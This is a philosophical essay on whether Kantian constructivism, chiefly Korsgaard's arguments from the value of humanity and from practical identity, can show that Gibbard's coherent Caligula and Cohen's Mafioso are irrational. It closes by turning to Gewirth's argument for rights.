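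In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to make the fanatic's position harder to maintain. He claimed that if I fully grasp how much a victim wants his suffering to stop, I must come to want, just as strongly, that it should stop if I were in his position. The fanatic then has to weigh these new preferences against his ideal, and they will normally outweigh it. Hare accepted that, under his theory, a fanatic whose preference was stronger than all the others combined would be right to act on it, but he did not expect such a fanatic to exist.

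If Caligula tortures for fun, he is not a fanatic, since he would hate to be tortured himself. But he can avoid Hare's argument by judging only that he has reason to torture people, not that he *ought* to. He can then agree that anyone with his tastes would have the same reason to torture him. A tennis player can see that her opponent has reason to aim at her weak backhand without wanting him to do it.

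Kantians can reply that Hare let the result depend on what people are willing to accept. Korsgaard insists that what someone can will is not a matter of personal taste. Herman's argument is also meant to hold whether or not the agent minds the outcome. The Nazi uses his powers in everything he does, so he is committed to willing that he keep them, whatever he says about the camps. Kant's test is whether Caligula can will a world of torturers, which requires more than agreeing that other people would have their reasons.

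This is a good reply to a Caligula who wants to do the torturing himself for many years. It is much weaker against a Caligula whose only policy is to maximise suffering, and Korsgaard's answer to another objection shows why. F. H. Bradley objected that nobody could universalise the maxim of helping the poor, because if everyone followed it there would soon be no poor people left to help. She answers that a world without poverty achieves the benefactor's purpose in a better way. By the same reasoning, a world full of torturers could give the maximiser far more suffering than he could produce alone. He might lose his own powers there, but he valued them only as means. To show that he cannot universalise his policy, a Kantian would have to show that he must value those powers as more than means.

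### Why should he take the test?

Suppose that Caligula cannot will his maxim as a universal law. Korsgaard warned in 1985 that a contradiction in a universalised maxim does not prove that the maxim itself is contradictory. Caligula can consistently want to torture people while not wanting everyone else to. He contradicts himself only if he wills his maxim as a law for all, which he has no intention of doing. Kant therefore needs his deduction to show that a rational agent must act only on principles that he could will as universal laws.

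In her 2024 article, Korsgaard sets out the opening argument of the deduction roughly as follows.

1. A rational agent has to act on the assumption that he is free, meaning that nothing outside his will determines what he chooses.
2. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws, so it must have a law.
3. Since the will is free, it cannot get this law from anything outside itself.
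4. A law that depends on nothing further can only require that the agent's principles themselves have the form of a law, and so hold for all rational beings.
5. That requirement is the moral law, so it is the law of a free will.

Kant thought he needed something more, because he could not see how pure reason could move anyone to act. He had no such worry about the requirement to take the means to one's ends, since he supposed the desire for the end supplied the motive. Korsgaard thinks this was a mistake. Someone has a reason to exercise if he wills to be healthy, which involves setting himself to bring it about, but not if he merely wants to be healthy. The requirement to take the means comes from the nature of action, and she thinks the moral requirement does too, so it needs no special deduction.

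This is a fair point against Caligula. He spares the popular senator to keep his throne, and would think himself a fool if he didn't. If he asks why he should obey a law that does not come from his desires, Korsgaard can answer that he already obeys such a law when he spares the senator.

But Korsgaard's comparison is not enough to establish morality. She says that an action must be effective, and that its effects count as the agent's own only if he chose its principle for himself. Caligula's actions seem to meet both conditions. According to Korsgaard, Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to treat as laws are those we would take to be laws for anyone in our circumstances. Caligula denies this connection, and in the article she says only what would follow if it holds.

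Kant allowed for someone rather like Caligula. In a footnote in his book on religion (1793), which Korsgaard quotes, he describes a supremely rational being who calculates how to satisfy his inclinations as fully as possible and never suspects that there is a moral law. Kant adds that if we did not find the law within us, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it. Korsgaard rejects the footnote because she thinks both requirements are necessary features of action. Kant thought human beings are not like this. He held that every human choice involves both morality and self-love, and that a wicked person makes morality conditional on self-love. On this view, a human Caligula would know the law, as the scoundrel does.

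In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that the moral law neither needs nor can have a deduction, and he calls our awareness of it a "fact of reason". Many commentators think this reversed his position in the *Groundwork*. Ware, in *Kant's deductions of morality and freedom*, disagrees, because he thinks the *Groundwork*'s argument already rested on a moral conception of the world to which rational beings belong. If Ware is right, Kant never tried to argue anyone into morality from non-moral premises, so his argument doesn't fail just because Caligula is unmoved. But in that case Kant hasn't shown that Caligula is incoherent either. Korsgaard's best-known attempt to show this incoherence starts from the value Caligula places on himself.

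## Must Caligula value his victims' humanity because he values his own?

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard admits that the argument from free will does not establish morality. She separates two principles that Kant treated as one. The categorical imperative requires an agent to act only on maxims he can will to be laws, while the moral law requires him to act only on maxims that all rational beings could agree to act on together. She thinks a free will must follow the first, but the first does not settle whom the agent's law has to cover. An egoist's law covers only the interests of his own life. Even a man who does whatever he feels like at the moment has a sort of law, since he treats each desire as a reason. So Caligula could follow his own law faithfully without ever considering whether his prisoners could agree to it.

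She next argues that Caligula already values humanity in himself, and that his prisoners have it too. Kantians use "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends and act for reasons, not kindness or membership in the human species.

### The argument with Caligula as the agent

1. Caligula feels an urge to have a prisoner racked. Unlike a leopard, he can step back from the urge and ask whether to act on it.
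2. Once he has asked, he cannot go ahead unless he takes the urge to be a reason.
3. He takes it to be a reason because it fits a practical identity, some description under which he values himself, such as emperor or connoisseur of pain.
4. He could give up any one of these identities. But if he had none at all, he would have no reasons and could not act.
5. He needs such identities only because he is a reflective being who has to act for reasons. So they matter to him only if it matters that he is a being of this kind.
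6. He must therefore value his own humanity if he is to act at all.
7. His prisoners have the same humanity, so he must value theirs too, and he may not use it for his amusement.

The first six steps concern Caligula alone. Korsgaard says they do not settle what he owes to anyone else, and she gives a separate argument for the seventh. But even the sixth would give every possible agent a value in common. According to Kerstein (2001), she thinks that anyone who refuses to regard humanity as valuable is left with complete practical scepticism, the view that nobody has reason to do anything. Caligula cannot accept this view, because he thinks he has excellent reasons to torture people.

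Caligula can easily accept the first two steps. He already reflects on his urges, which is why he has not killed the popular senator.

The third step is less secure. When Caligula orders another turn of the rack, he may be thinking about the screams and not about himself. A Kantian can reply that if he had to explain why the screams matter, he would end up describing the sort of man he is. That may be right, but the description might be only "a man who loves torture", and he could love torture without admiring himself for it. If he does value himself as a connoisseur of pain, we can ask whether such an identity can create obligations, as Cohen does with his Mafioso example. Korsgaard's argument for humanity does not depend on the answer.

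### Does he value his humanity or only need it?

The fifth step moves from the identities Caligula happens to have to his need for some identity or other. Korsgaard illustrates the move with a communitarian, who thinks people need to belong to particular communities and traditions. Once he argues that everyone needs such ties, he is relying on more than loyalty to his own community. He recognizes that his ties matter to him partly because human beings need ties, so he must also think it matters that human beings get what they need.

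This seems right about the communitarian, because he has a general theory of what people need and cares about it, but Caligula has no such theory. His reason for loving torture is not that everyone needs something to live for, and if he lost his taste for it, he would not be consoled to hear that stamp collecting would meet the same need. His need for an identity may explain why he has one, but it isn't his reason for valuing the one he has.

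Korsgaard presents her argument as a new version of one she finds in Kant. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, illustrates the older version with someone who decides to eat a piece of chocolate. He takes eating it to be good, but it is good only because he wants it. Wanting it is not enough, since a man with gout may want red meat that will make him ill. Satisfying the desire must also contribute to the person's happiness. His happiness is good only if he deserves it, and he deserves it only if he has a good will. The chain of conditions ends with the good will, which is the capacity for rational choice, properly exercised. So in choosing the chocolate, he presupposes that this capacity is good without any further condition.

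On this version of the argument, Caligula would have to suppose that he deserves to spend his evening torturing people. But he would stop asking why torture is worthwhile well before reaching that point, because he thinks it is worthwhile for its own sake.

The Kantian will say that screams cannot be valuable in themselves, since constructivists deny that anything is valuable independently of valuers. Caligula can agree, and say that the screams are valuable because he values them and that nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything. Nothing would then be worth doing without his capacity to value things.

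But a condition of value need not itself be valuable. In a passage Ridge quotes in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Korsgaard says that rational nature is the condition of the goodness of everything else and must therefore have unconditional value itself. The second claim does not follow from the first. Medicine is valuable only because people fall ill, and nobody values illness on that account. Torture would be pointless to Caligula if his prisoners felt no pain, so their capacity to suffer is a condition of nearly everything he values, and he values that capacity as a means. He could see his own capacity to choose in the same way.

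Nor does someone need to have a status in order to confer it. A registrar can marry couples all day and remain single herself.

John Skorupski made a similar objection. Stern (2011) reports in *The Value of Humanity* that Skorupski asked whether some things might be worth doing even if humanity were worthless, and complained that the proof seemed to need "contagious magic". Stern thinks Korsgaard could reply that it is just as magical for things to have value in themselves. This is a fair reply to a realist, but it does not answer a Caligula who thinks that all value comes from his own valuing and that he himself has no value.

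Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, accepts that she does not need the general rule that a condition of all value must itself be valuable. She now relies on an account of valuing people, which she says is treating the things they choose or care about as worth pursuing. We each take what is important to us to matter enough to determine our ends, simply because it is important to us. In doing so, we show that we value ourselves.

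This is a better argument, and it fits one sort of Caligula very well. An emperor who is bored after dinner and has a man racked for entertainment plainly thinks his own amusement matters a great deal, so we shouldn't believe him if he says he has no particular regard for himself.

But some villains don't pursue their ends merely because those ends are theirs. Suppose a physician offers Caligula a drug that will make him lose interest in torture and love gardening, which he will enjoy just as much. If he cares about torture only for the fun, he has no strong reason to refuse. But if his only policy is to maximise suffering, he would refuse. He would expect the drug to make him want to garden, and he would think this a disaster because there would be less suffering. So he does not treat things as worth pursuing just because he cares about them.

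A Kantian might answer that even the maximiser trusts his own judgement about what is worth doing, and that this is a kind of self-respect. But anyone who makes up his mind about anything trusts his judgement to that extent, and a juror can rely on her own view of the evidence without thinking that she is important.

### What does "must" mean?

Suppose Korsgaard is nevertheless right that an agent must value his humanity. Street (2012), in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, objects that this "must" can be read in two ways, and that neither reading gives a constructivist what she needs.

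On the first reading, the sentence states a substantive normative truth, that every agent has a reason to value his own humanity whatever he thinks about it. Caligula would then violate a real requirement if he didn't value his. But constructivists hold that all reasons come from agents' own standpoints, so they can't assume a reason that exists independently of those standpoints. A realist could assume one, and she wouldn't need Korsgaard's argument.

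On the second reading, the sentence states a conceptual truth, like "To be a parent, one needs to have children". A childless man is not a parent, but that gives him no reason to have children. Similarly, Street says, someone who takes nothing to be a reason is not an agent, but he is not failing to do something he has reason to do.

Street's objection differs from the "shmagency" objection, which concerns what reason anyone has to be an agent at all. She accepts that reasons can arise from the standpoint of people who are already agents, but doubts that a truth about what counts as an agent can supply a reason.

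Korsgaard can reply that the argument has to be considered from the agent's own point of view. As Stern explains, she calls it a transcendental argument, which starts from something we cannot doubt and works out what makes it possible. Here the starting point is that we act for reasons. The usual worry about such arguments is that they show only what we have to believe, which might still be false. She answers that value is like colour. Someone who looks inside another person's skull will not find the colours that person sees, and someone who studies agents from the outside will find only that they take themselves to be valuable. But Caligula is an agent who has to decide what to do, and if he cannot decide anything without taking his humanity to be valuable, he can hardly doubt its value while deciding.

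Gibbard defends Korsgaard on this point, although he invented Caligula to oppose her. He writes in his 1999 review, in a passage Stern quotes, that if she is right, thinking humanity valuable is "an inseparable part of thinking what to do and why". We can find out whether humanity is valuable only by thinking about how to live, so if all such thinking concludes that it is, we have no other way to reach a different answer.

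The second reading seems less harmless than Street suggests. Suppose Caligula believes that all the senators are cowards and that Lucius is a senator. Logic alone does not require him to believe anything about Lucius, but these two beliefs logically imply that Lucius is a coward, so he is committed to that conclusion. Similarly, if it were a conceptual truth that valuing anything involves valuing one's humanity, then Caligula's valuing torture would commit him to valuing his own humanity. The commitment would come from his own standpoint, not from an independent reason. Some Kantians instead argue that certain goods are necessary means to whatever an agent wants.

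But this reply works only if valuing something involves valuing one's humanity. The conceptual truth in Street's example is the much weaker claim that an agent must take something or other to be a reason. This is roughly the fourth step of the argument, and Caligula meets this requirement by valuing torture.

Korsgaard tries to get further by asking her reader whether it really matters what human beings do and whether they live up to their identities. She thinks the reader must answer that it does. If Caligula sets aside everything he values before answering, then on a constructivist view he has nothing left to base an answer on. If he keeps his love of torture, he can answer that his continued ability to act for reasons matters very much, because without it the torture would stop. He would then value his humanity as a means to torture, as he values his jailers.

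### From his own choosing to choosing as such

We can grant the sixth step anyway, at least for the Caligula who tortures people for fun. He values himself, and we can suppose that he values himself for his capacity to set his own ends. The argument still has to show that he must value the same capacity in his prisoners.

Korsgaard herself rejects the argument that consistency requires Caligula to value his victims' humanity. According to that argument, if his humanity makes his desires into reasons, then a prisoner's humanity makes the prisoner's desires into reasons too. She replies that consistency can make Caligula admit that the prisoner's desires are reasons *for the prisoner*, just as his own are reasons for him, but it cannot make him treat them as reasons for himself. The two men could agree completely about who has which reasons and remain, as she puts it, "eternally at odds".

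She adds that even if the argument worked, it would give the wrong explanation of why Caligula should treat the prisoner decently. It would show that he owed this to himself, because he values his own humanity, but most people think he owes it to the prisoner.

Gibbard's coherent Caligula challenges the idea that consistency is enough for morality. Korsgaard wants to conclude that Caligula must value his victims' humanity, but her argument concludes only that he must value his own.

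- Every agent must value his own humanity.
- Every agent must value every agent's humanity.

Even if everyone must value his own humanity, it does not follow that everyone must value everybody's, just as the rule that every taxpayer must sign his own tax return does not imply that every taxpayer must sign everybody's. Whether Caligula must value his victims' humanity depends on why he values his own choosing. If he thinks it matters because it is choosing, he contradicts himself when he says that the prisoner's choosing doesn't matter. But he might instead think that his choosing matters to him because it is his. Applied consistently to everyone, that reason implies only that the prisoner's choosing matters to the prisoner. Caligula already accepts this and uses it to judge which threats will work.

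Caligula can therefore treat like cases alike and go on torturing. Consistency would rule this out only if it forbade valuing something because it is one's own. But people often value things for this reason, and they aren't being inconsistent. A woman can treasure her grandmother's watch, for example, and be indifferent to another of the same make. If it is wrong to value one's own choosing in this way, that must be because of a moral principle, such as that people matter equally, which Caligula does not accept.

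The Kantian can reply that Caligula cannot choose whichever description suits him. In Kahn's account of the chocolate argument, the questions end with the capacity for rational choice itself, not that capacity as it occurs in someone who enjoys philosophy or likes coffee. So to be consistent, Caligula must respect it in anyone who has it. On this view, he has added "because it is mine" afterwards to avoid a conclusion he dislikes.

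Kahn describes a similar dispute over animals. Korsgaard now argues that in valuing ourselves we also value our animal nature, since we care about avoiding pain, and that we must therefore value it in other animals. Critics suggested that we might value our animal nature only as that of a *rational* being. Korsgaard replied that anyone who claimed this would be lying or deceiving himself. She asks us to imagine that we are about to lose our reason permanently and can decide now whether someone will torture us afterwards. She doesn't believe anyone could honestly think the torture wouldn't matter. She also replied that nothing in the argument justifies the restriction to rational beings.

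Kahn disputes the first reply by citing his students' answers to a question. He asks them whether they should be afraid if someone is going to wipe their brains clean and then torture them, and only a small handful say yes. Kahn acknowledges that losing one's memories is not the same as losing one's reason, and the students' answers are weak evidence of how they would feel if they actually faced torture. But he only needs to show that someone could sincerely value a feature of himself under a narrow description.

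The corresponding charge against Caligula is even less plausible. It isn't strange for a man to care whether he gets his own way but not whether other people get theirs. The second reply doesn't help either. Nothing in the argument requires him to value choosing wherever it occurs, even if nothing requires him to value it only in himself. Korsgaard has to establish the first requirement, because she claims that no coherent agent could fail to value choosing wherever it occurs.

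### The prisoner speaks

Korsgaard thinks that the prisoner can change Caligula's situation by talking to him. In her example, one stranger is tormenting another, and the victim says, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would resent it, not just dislike it, which means that he would think the other person was obliged to stop. This obligation would come simply from his own objection, which he would make as a person like any other. So he must admit that the victim's objection obliges him in the same way.

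This argument is more than an appeal to consistency, since it starts from a feeling that nearly everyone would have, and it may well work on most people. But Caligula could hate being tortured and do all he could to prevent it without resenting it. He might think of his torturer as he would a leopard loose in the palace, as something to escape or kill. Or he might resent the torture because he thinks nobody should do such things to an emperor, in which case he is objecting as an emperor rather than as a person like any other.

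Korsgaard grants that her argument would not work on a man who said that being tortured would be terrible for him, but that he, after all, was himself. She does not think anyone can really take this view. To understand the prisoner's words as words, Caligula has to recognise that both he and the prisoner are someone. He can accept this, because he has always known that the prisoner is someone and would not enjoy torturing him otherwise.

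Korsgaard's deeper claim is that reasons are by nature shareable. She models it on Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no essentially private language. If she is right, the prisoner's reason for wanting the rack stopped is also a reason for Caligula. Caligula could reply that he shares it in the only sense that language requires, because he understands it and the prisoner could explain it to anyone. Stern reports that Skorupski made the same point about the egoist, arguing that other people can understand the egoist's reasons, and even accept that they are good reasons for him, without having those reasons themselves.

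### The missing premise

The Kantian might also appeal to the way agents regard their ends. The first premise of Kahn's reconstruction is that rational agents necessarily represent their ends as *objectively* good, and Korsgaard still says that we take what is good for us to be good absolutely. If Caligula thought of his fun this way, he would be claiming that it was worth pursuing from anyone's point of view. He could hardly support that claim by saying that the fun was his. Whatever made it good would have to be something anyone could recognise as valuable, and the prisoner's capacity to set ends would then seem to have as good a claim to value as Caligula's own.

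But Caligula only has to think that his fun is good enough for *him* to pursue, not that it is good absolutely. He does not expect the prisoner or the guards to see any merit in it. Kahn notes that some philosophers deny that agents must see their ends as objectively good, and that others deny that agents must see them as good at all. Caligula does see his end as good, so he can reject the premise without going as far as the second group.

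Even if Caligula came to value his prisoners' humanity, he might not stop torturing them. Korsgaard says in a note that her argument does not imply that obligations from our humanity always override those from our other identities, and she doesn't explain how to settle conflicts between them. So the Kantian would still have to show that the prisoners' claim outweighs Caligula's pleasure.

The proof first needs the premise that anyone who treats his own capacity to set ends as a source of reasons for himself must also treat the same capacity in anyone else as a source of reasons for himself.

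## What does Cohen's Mafioso show about obligations that rest on identity?

Korsgaard's argument about humanity builds on the simpler idea that people bind themselves by having practical identities. A woman who thinks of herself as a mother has reason to get up at night for her child, and if she stayed in bed she would fail by her own standards. G. A. Cohen attacked this idea in *Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law*, his commentary in the 1996 edition of Korsgaard's lectures. He asked how a law can bind the person who made it, since that person can presumably repeal it. He also used the example of a Mafioso to ask why such a law should be a moral one.

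### Can a lawgiver bind himself?

Thomas Hobbes and the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that obligations come only from a lawgiver who can punish disobedience. Korsgaard explains their view with an example from her department. Any philosophy student has good reasons to take a course in logic, but only the department's students are *required* to, because the department can refuse them a degree. She thinks we each have a similar authority over ourselves, which comes from our capacity to reflect on what we do. The penalty for disobeying it is a loss of self. Brown (2013) notes in *Reasons and Reflective Endorsement in Christine Korsgaard's The Sources of Normativity* that she thinks this loss can be worse than death.

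But a student who was also the head of the department could excuse himself from logic. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes similarly argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any that trouble him. Cohen thinks this goes slightly too far. A king who has banned hunting on Sundays does break the law if he hunts on a Sunday without first repealing the ban. But he can repeal it in a moment, and Cohen concludes that "there's not much 'must' in a 'must' that you can readily get rid of".

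Kant can answer the objection that people could repeal a law they make for themselves, because his moral law comes from reason, which is the same in everyone. But Korsgaard's laws come from identities such as mother, citizen or friend, which differ from person to person and which people sometimes give up.

Cohen also doubts that violating an obligation threatens a person's identity as severely as Korsgaard says. In a passage Downing quotes on a philosophy blog, Cohen calls it "a huge exaggeration" to say that obligation is always a reaction to a threatened loss of identity. He says that if he gave nothing to distant people who are dying, he would feel bad but would still be himself. He might even think his selfishness was typical of him.

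Korsgaard answers the point about repeal by arguing that someone whose decisions changed with every new impulse would not have a will. To decide anything, a person has to adopt a principle that also covers other occasions, and he can't drop it without a reason. So he is less free than Hobbes's king, who needs no reason to repeal a law.

In *Willing the Law* (2004, collected in *Self to Self*), Velleman objects that this account makes reasons too easy to come by. If a person's principles determine what counts as a reason, he can adopt a new principle that gives him a reason to abandon the old one. A man who has sworn off drink could decide that birthdays are an exception, and he would then have a reason to drink on his birthday.

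Velleman thinks Korsgaard can solve this problem, because she says that principles normally work on impulses a person already has. The person can't choose these impulses at the moment of action, and the identities behind them take time to change. A man who has sworn off drink, for example, can't suddenly become a carefree drinker. This explains why a self-made law is hard to repeal, but the difficulty comes from the man's psychology, which would make a bad law just as hard to repeal as a good one.

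### An order to kill an informer

Cohen's Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, which matters to him as much as ordinary moral principles matter to other people. He does not believe in helping people because they are suffering, or in keeping promises because they are promises. When the code requires him to do something hideous, he would like to run away, but he steels himself and does it. Cohen admits that he idealised the character, since an expert told him that real Mafiosi are less heroic.

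Suppose Salvatore joined the Mafia at nineteen. His boss tells him that Enzo, a friend from school, has been talking to the police, and that Salvatore must kill him tonight. Salvatore feels sick. He is fond of Enzo, who talked only because the police threatened to jail his son. A boat leaves for Tunis at nine, and Salvatore badly wants to be on it.

But when he reflects on his urge to run, he decides that a man of honour would resist it, and that if he ran, he could never again think of himself as one. So he misses the boat and loads his gun. In Korsgaard's theory, our identities give us reasons, and we have an obligation not to do what they forbid. Salvatore's identity forbids him to let Enzo go, so he seems to have an obligation to kill him.

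An honest accountant who has to report her brother for fraud might have the same experience as Salvatore. She feels sick and would like to look the other way, but she thinks she could not live with herself if she did. Korsgaard's description fits both of them equally well. Cohen concludes that Korsgaard has described what it is like to be under an obligation, but has not shown that our obligations are moral ones.

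The form of Salvatore's principle might rule it out. Brown discusses an example that Korsgaard takes from Plato, about a man who refuses to return a borrowed weapon. His maxim is bad if he refuses because he wants the weapon for himself, but good if he refuses because the owner has gone mad and may hurt someone. Since the act is the same in both cases, Korsgaard attributes the difference to how the act and its purpose fit together.

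Salvatore's maxim is to kill Enzo because Enzo broke his oath and put his friends in danger. Like Hare's fanatic, Salvatore gains nothing from the killing and sincerely believes that his friends should kill him if he ever informs on them. He can also meet Herman's demand that an agent protect his own ability to act, because a law against informers does not threaten a man who keeps quiet. A Kantian could object that Enzo has not agreed to die, but Korsgaard has granted that acting on a law does not by itself require everyone's agreement.

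### Korsgaard's reply

Korsgaard says that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, because "it is the endorsement that does the normative work". She has agreed with Cohen that a person is bound by the law he makes for himself until he makes another, and she applies this to the Mafioso too. She admits that it would be tidier to say he only feels as if he had an obligation, and that this would spare her some criticism.

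Korsgaard thinks the Mafioso also has a deeper obligation to leave the Mafia. If he asked himself why it matters that he should be strong and keep his honour, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. If her argument about humanity works, he would then have to value everyone's humanity, which he could not do while remaining a Mafioso. She adds that reflection has its own rule, which is to keep going until there are no more questions to ask, and that the Mafioso has broken it by stopping at his code.

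So Salvatore has an obligation to shoot Enzo and a deeper obligation to stop being the kind of man who has to. Korsgaard says that we should not encourage him to stick to his code, and should try to bring him to a point where he can no longer accept living like this. That could take years, too long to affect whether he shoots Enzo before the boat leaves at nine.

### Velleman's concession

Velleman thinks Korsgaard's reply commits her to what he calls concessive Kantianism, a weaker view than Kant's. Kant holds that a wrongdoer is always an irrational agent, and also that his wrong act is always irrational, because the balance of reasons is against it. Velleman keeps the first claim and gives up the second.

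His example is someone who wants both great wealth and a simple life of reflection. She may be very good at weighing the reasons that come from these goals, and each of her decisions may be right given those reasons. But it is still irrational of her to hold on to two goals that she cannot achieve together. The fault lies in the set of reasons she has given herself, and she is responsible for it because she can change what she wants or how she lives over time.

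In the same way, Salvatore may have sufficient reason to shoot Enzo, although it is irrational of him to be a man with such reasons. Velleman explains why Salvatore's humanity does not simply forbid the killing. For Kant, a man who decides to kill thereby adopts a principle of killing, and the contradiction this involves should stop him. But Korsgaard's Mafioso adopted his principle years ago and has not repealed it, so he does not have to adopt it again to shoot Enzo. Korsgaard needs lasting commitments of this kind to answer Cohen's point about repeal.

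Velleman still thinks the killing is wrong, but he gives up the idea that Salvatore always has sufficient reason, at the moment of acting, to do what morality requires. Salvatore might reason his way out of the Mafia in time. When he is about to kill, however, he could only drop the gun and walk away, which Velleman calls an irrational leap to a greater rationality. He would have to pretend for a moment that he was simply a human being who had never sworn an oath, and act on the few reasons he would have left. Velleman takes a similar middle position in *How We Get Along*, where he holds that practical reasoning favours morality but does not guarantee it.

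This seems to underestimate Salvatore's reasons against shooting. If he has reason to leave the Mafia, he has reason to begin by disobeying this order, since killing a friend for the Mafia would tie him to it more closely. And if an identity he took on at nineteen can give him a reason to shoot without his adopting it again, his identity as a human being, which he has had for longer, should be able to give him a reason not to.

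But these reasons may not be strong enough, since Korsgaard leaves open whether obligations that come from our humanity override the others. Velleman's conclusion may therefore be right even if his explanation is wrong.

### Has Salvatore thought hard enough?

Mitchell-Yellin (2016), in *Deep Reflection*, defends the orthodox Kantian view that immorality is always irrational, because moral obligations are inescapable and override all others. He argues that Cohen and Velleman both make the mistake of overlooking how inadequate reflection leads people to act immorally. He also says that Cohen exaggerates the difference between Kant and Korsgaard over where moral norms come from, and that Korsgaard's early paper *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) can answer the Mafioso example. Korsgaard argues there that a reason may fail to move someone because he is not being fully rational. If so,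 Salvatore may have a duty to spare Enzo even though he feels none.

Mitchell-Yellin objects that Velleman reads his own theory of agency into Korsgaard's. For Velleman, a reason for an action is something that would make the action intelligible to the person doing it. Shooting informers is an intelligible thing for a mobster to do, so Velleman can easily conclude that Salvatore has good reason to shoot. But Korsgaard requires a reason to survive reflection, and Salvatore has so far reflected very little.

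An orthodox reader still has to explain why Korsgaard calls the Mafioso's obligation real. Perhaps it is like a court's verdict, which is binding until a higher court overturns it, even if it was mistaken from the start. In the same way, what Salvatore's code requires of him regarding Enzo would bind him for now, although he would reject that requirement if he reflected more fully.

Everything then depends on what fuller reflection involves. Korsgaard's rule that he should keep asking questions sounds purely formal, because it doesn't tell him what answers to give. Suppose he follows it:

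- Why kill Enzo? Because he broke his oath.
- Why does that matter? Because a man who lets it pass has no honour.
- Why does honour matter? Because without it I would be nobody.

The Kantian can now point out that Enzo needs to be somebody too. But Salvatore cannot get from valuing his own humanity to valuing Enzo's by asking "why?" again. He would have to give Enzo's need the same standing as his own, and a rule requiring this is already a moral rule.

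Bagnoli (2009), in *The Mafioso Case*, includes this requirement in her account of reflection. She argues that immoralists are not fully autonomous, because proper practical reflection involves relating to other people as equals. This is a plausible account of what is wrong with Salvatore, but he could reply that he never agreed to reflect in that way. Bagnoli thinks reason shows its authority over such a man by offering him a change that makes sense for him to undertake, and she does not claim that he would contradict himself. Salvatore might notice, for example, that what he loves about the Mafia is having friends who would do anything for him, and that he is about to shoot one of them. That might well persuade him to get on the boat, but he would not be inconsistent if it didn't.

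In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea argues that Korsgaard cannot justify the standards by which people are supposed to criticise their own identities. He thinks this leaves her torn between rigorism and voluntarism. If the standards bind Salvatore whatever he wills, his will is not the ultimate source of his obligations. If they bind him only because he has adopted them, he could have adopted others, and Cohen's question about repeal applies again.

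One of Korsgaard's standards does look formal and could make a difference to Salvatore. She thinks a commitment should survive our learning where it comes from. She says people would stop obeying morality if they believed Bernard Mandeville's story that politicians invented virtue to keep them in line. Salvatore might similarly discover that his code of silence mostly serves to keep his bosses rich and out of prison, and that they break it whenever it suits them. Many men would leave the Mafia on learning this. But a man who really believed in the code might keep following it, conclude that his bosses had disgraced it, and kill them as well.

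### Why he is a different test from Caligula

Salvatore, Cohen's Mafioso, hates what he is about to do but thinks he has to do it. He knows what duty feels like, which Caligula may not, because Caligula likes what he does and would stop if it bored him.

Salvatore also cares about loyalty and about particular people, so his values offer more grounds for an argument from consistency than Caligula's do. Enzo talked to the police out of loyalty to his son. If Salvatore admires loyalty wherever he finds it, he has to admire Enzo's, which makes it harder for him to see Enzo simply as a traitor. Or he may find that his friendship with Enzo is more central to his life than the code is, and then, by Street's rule, he should let Enzo go. There is no similar argument for sparing Caligula's prisoners, because Caligula has no loyalties that they could appeal to.

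But Salvatore may only value loyalty to his own side. A football supporter is not inconsistent when she cheers for only one team. Even if he spared Enzo out of friendship, Salvatore might keep breaking the fingers of shopkeepers he has never met. Consistency could make him a better friend without making him respect people in general.

Talking Salvatore out of the Mafia would therefore not refute the Caligula example. It would not fully answer Cohen either, because Cohen does not need his Mafioso to be ideally coherent. Salvatore might well give up his code after a year of honest thought, but for now he sincerely endorses a practical identity that requires him to kill his friend Enzo. If he also has an obligation to spare Enzo, Korsgaard has to derive it from the value of Enzo's humanity, because it does not follow from Salvatore's identity as a Mafioso.

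## Do the things every agent needs commit him to others' rights?

Caligula and Salvatore want very different things, but both need to be alive, able to move and free from restraint to get them. Some philosophers have tried to derive morality from needs like these, which an agent has whatever his practical identity is, and even if he doesn't value himself at all.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

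The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made the best-known attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In a summary that Toddington quotes, Gewirth says that every agent implicitly judges his purposes to be good, claims rights to whatever he needs to act, and must claim them for the sufficient reason that he is an agent. With Caligula as the agent, the steps in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* are roughly as follows.

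1. I torture people because I think it is worth doing.
2. I could not do this, or anything else, without freedom and well-being, so I must count them as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people ought not to take them from me, which means that I have a right to them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent has the same right, including the man on my rack.

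Gewirth defines freedom as control over one's behaviour through one's own unforced choices. Well-being starts with life, health and physical integrity, and extends to not being robbed or deceived and to having goods such as education and self-esteem. Torture takes away a victim's freedom and most of his well-being, so if Gewirth's argument is sound, Caligula contradicts himself every time he tortures someone.

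Gewirth argues that each agent, reasoning from his own point of view, has to accept every step, not that people have rights because they have needs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this proves only that all rational agents must *hold* that every agent has rights. That would still be enough to refute Caligula, because the question is whether he can be coherent.

Caligula can accept the first three steps. He can call his purpose good in Gewirth's sense if he thinks it is worth achieving by his own standards, just as a burglar thinks burglary is worth committing.

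The fifth step is stronger than it looks. Suppose Caligula says that he has a right to freedom only because he is emperor. A handout from Pomona College (2021) gives Gewirth's answer to such claims. If Caligula lost his throne, he would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so by the first four steps he would still have to claim the right. He therefore cannot make the right depend on being emperor. But this answer assumes the first four steps are sound.

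### From needing freedom to having a right to it

The fourth step, where Caligula claims a right, is the disputed one. Gewirth calls this a prudential right because Caligula claims it only to protect his own interests. It becomes a moral right only later, when the agent has to grant it to everyone, as Gewirth explains in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*. But even in claiming a prudential right, Caligula makes a demand on other people, which he did not do in the first three steps.

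The Pomona College handout presents the step as a proof by contradiction. Suppose Caligula denies that other people ought to leave him free. Then it is permissible for him to be without freedom. But he has said that he *must* have freedom, so he has contradicted himself.

Caligula can reply that he was using "must" in a different sense. He meant that he cannot torture anyone without freedom, which can be true even if other people do nothing wrong by taking his freedom away. A chess player can consistently believe that she must keep her queen to win and that her opponent may capture it.

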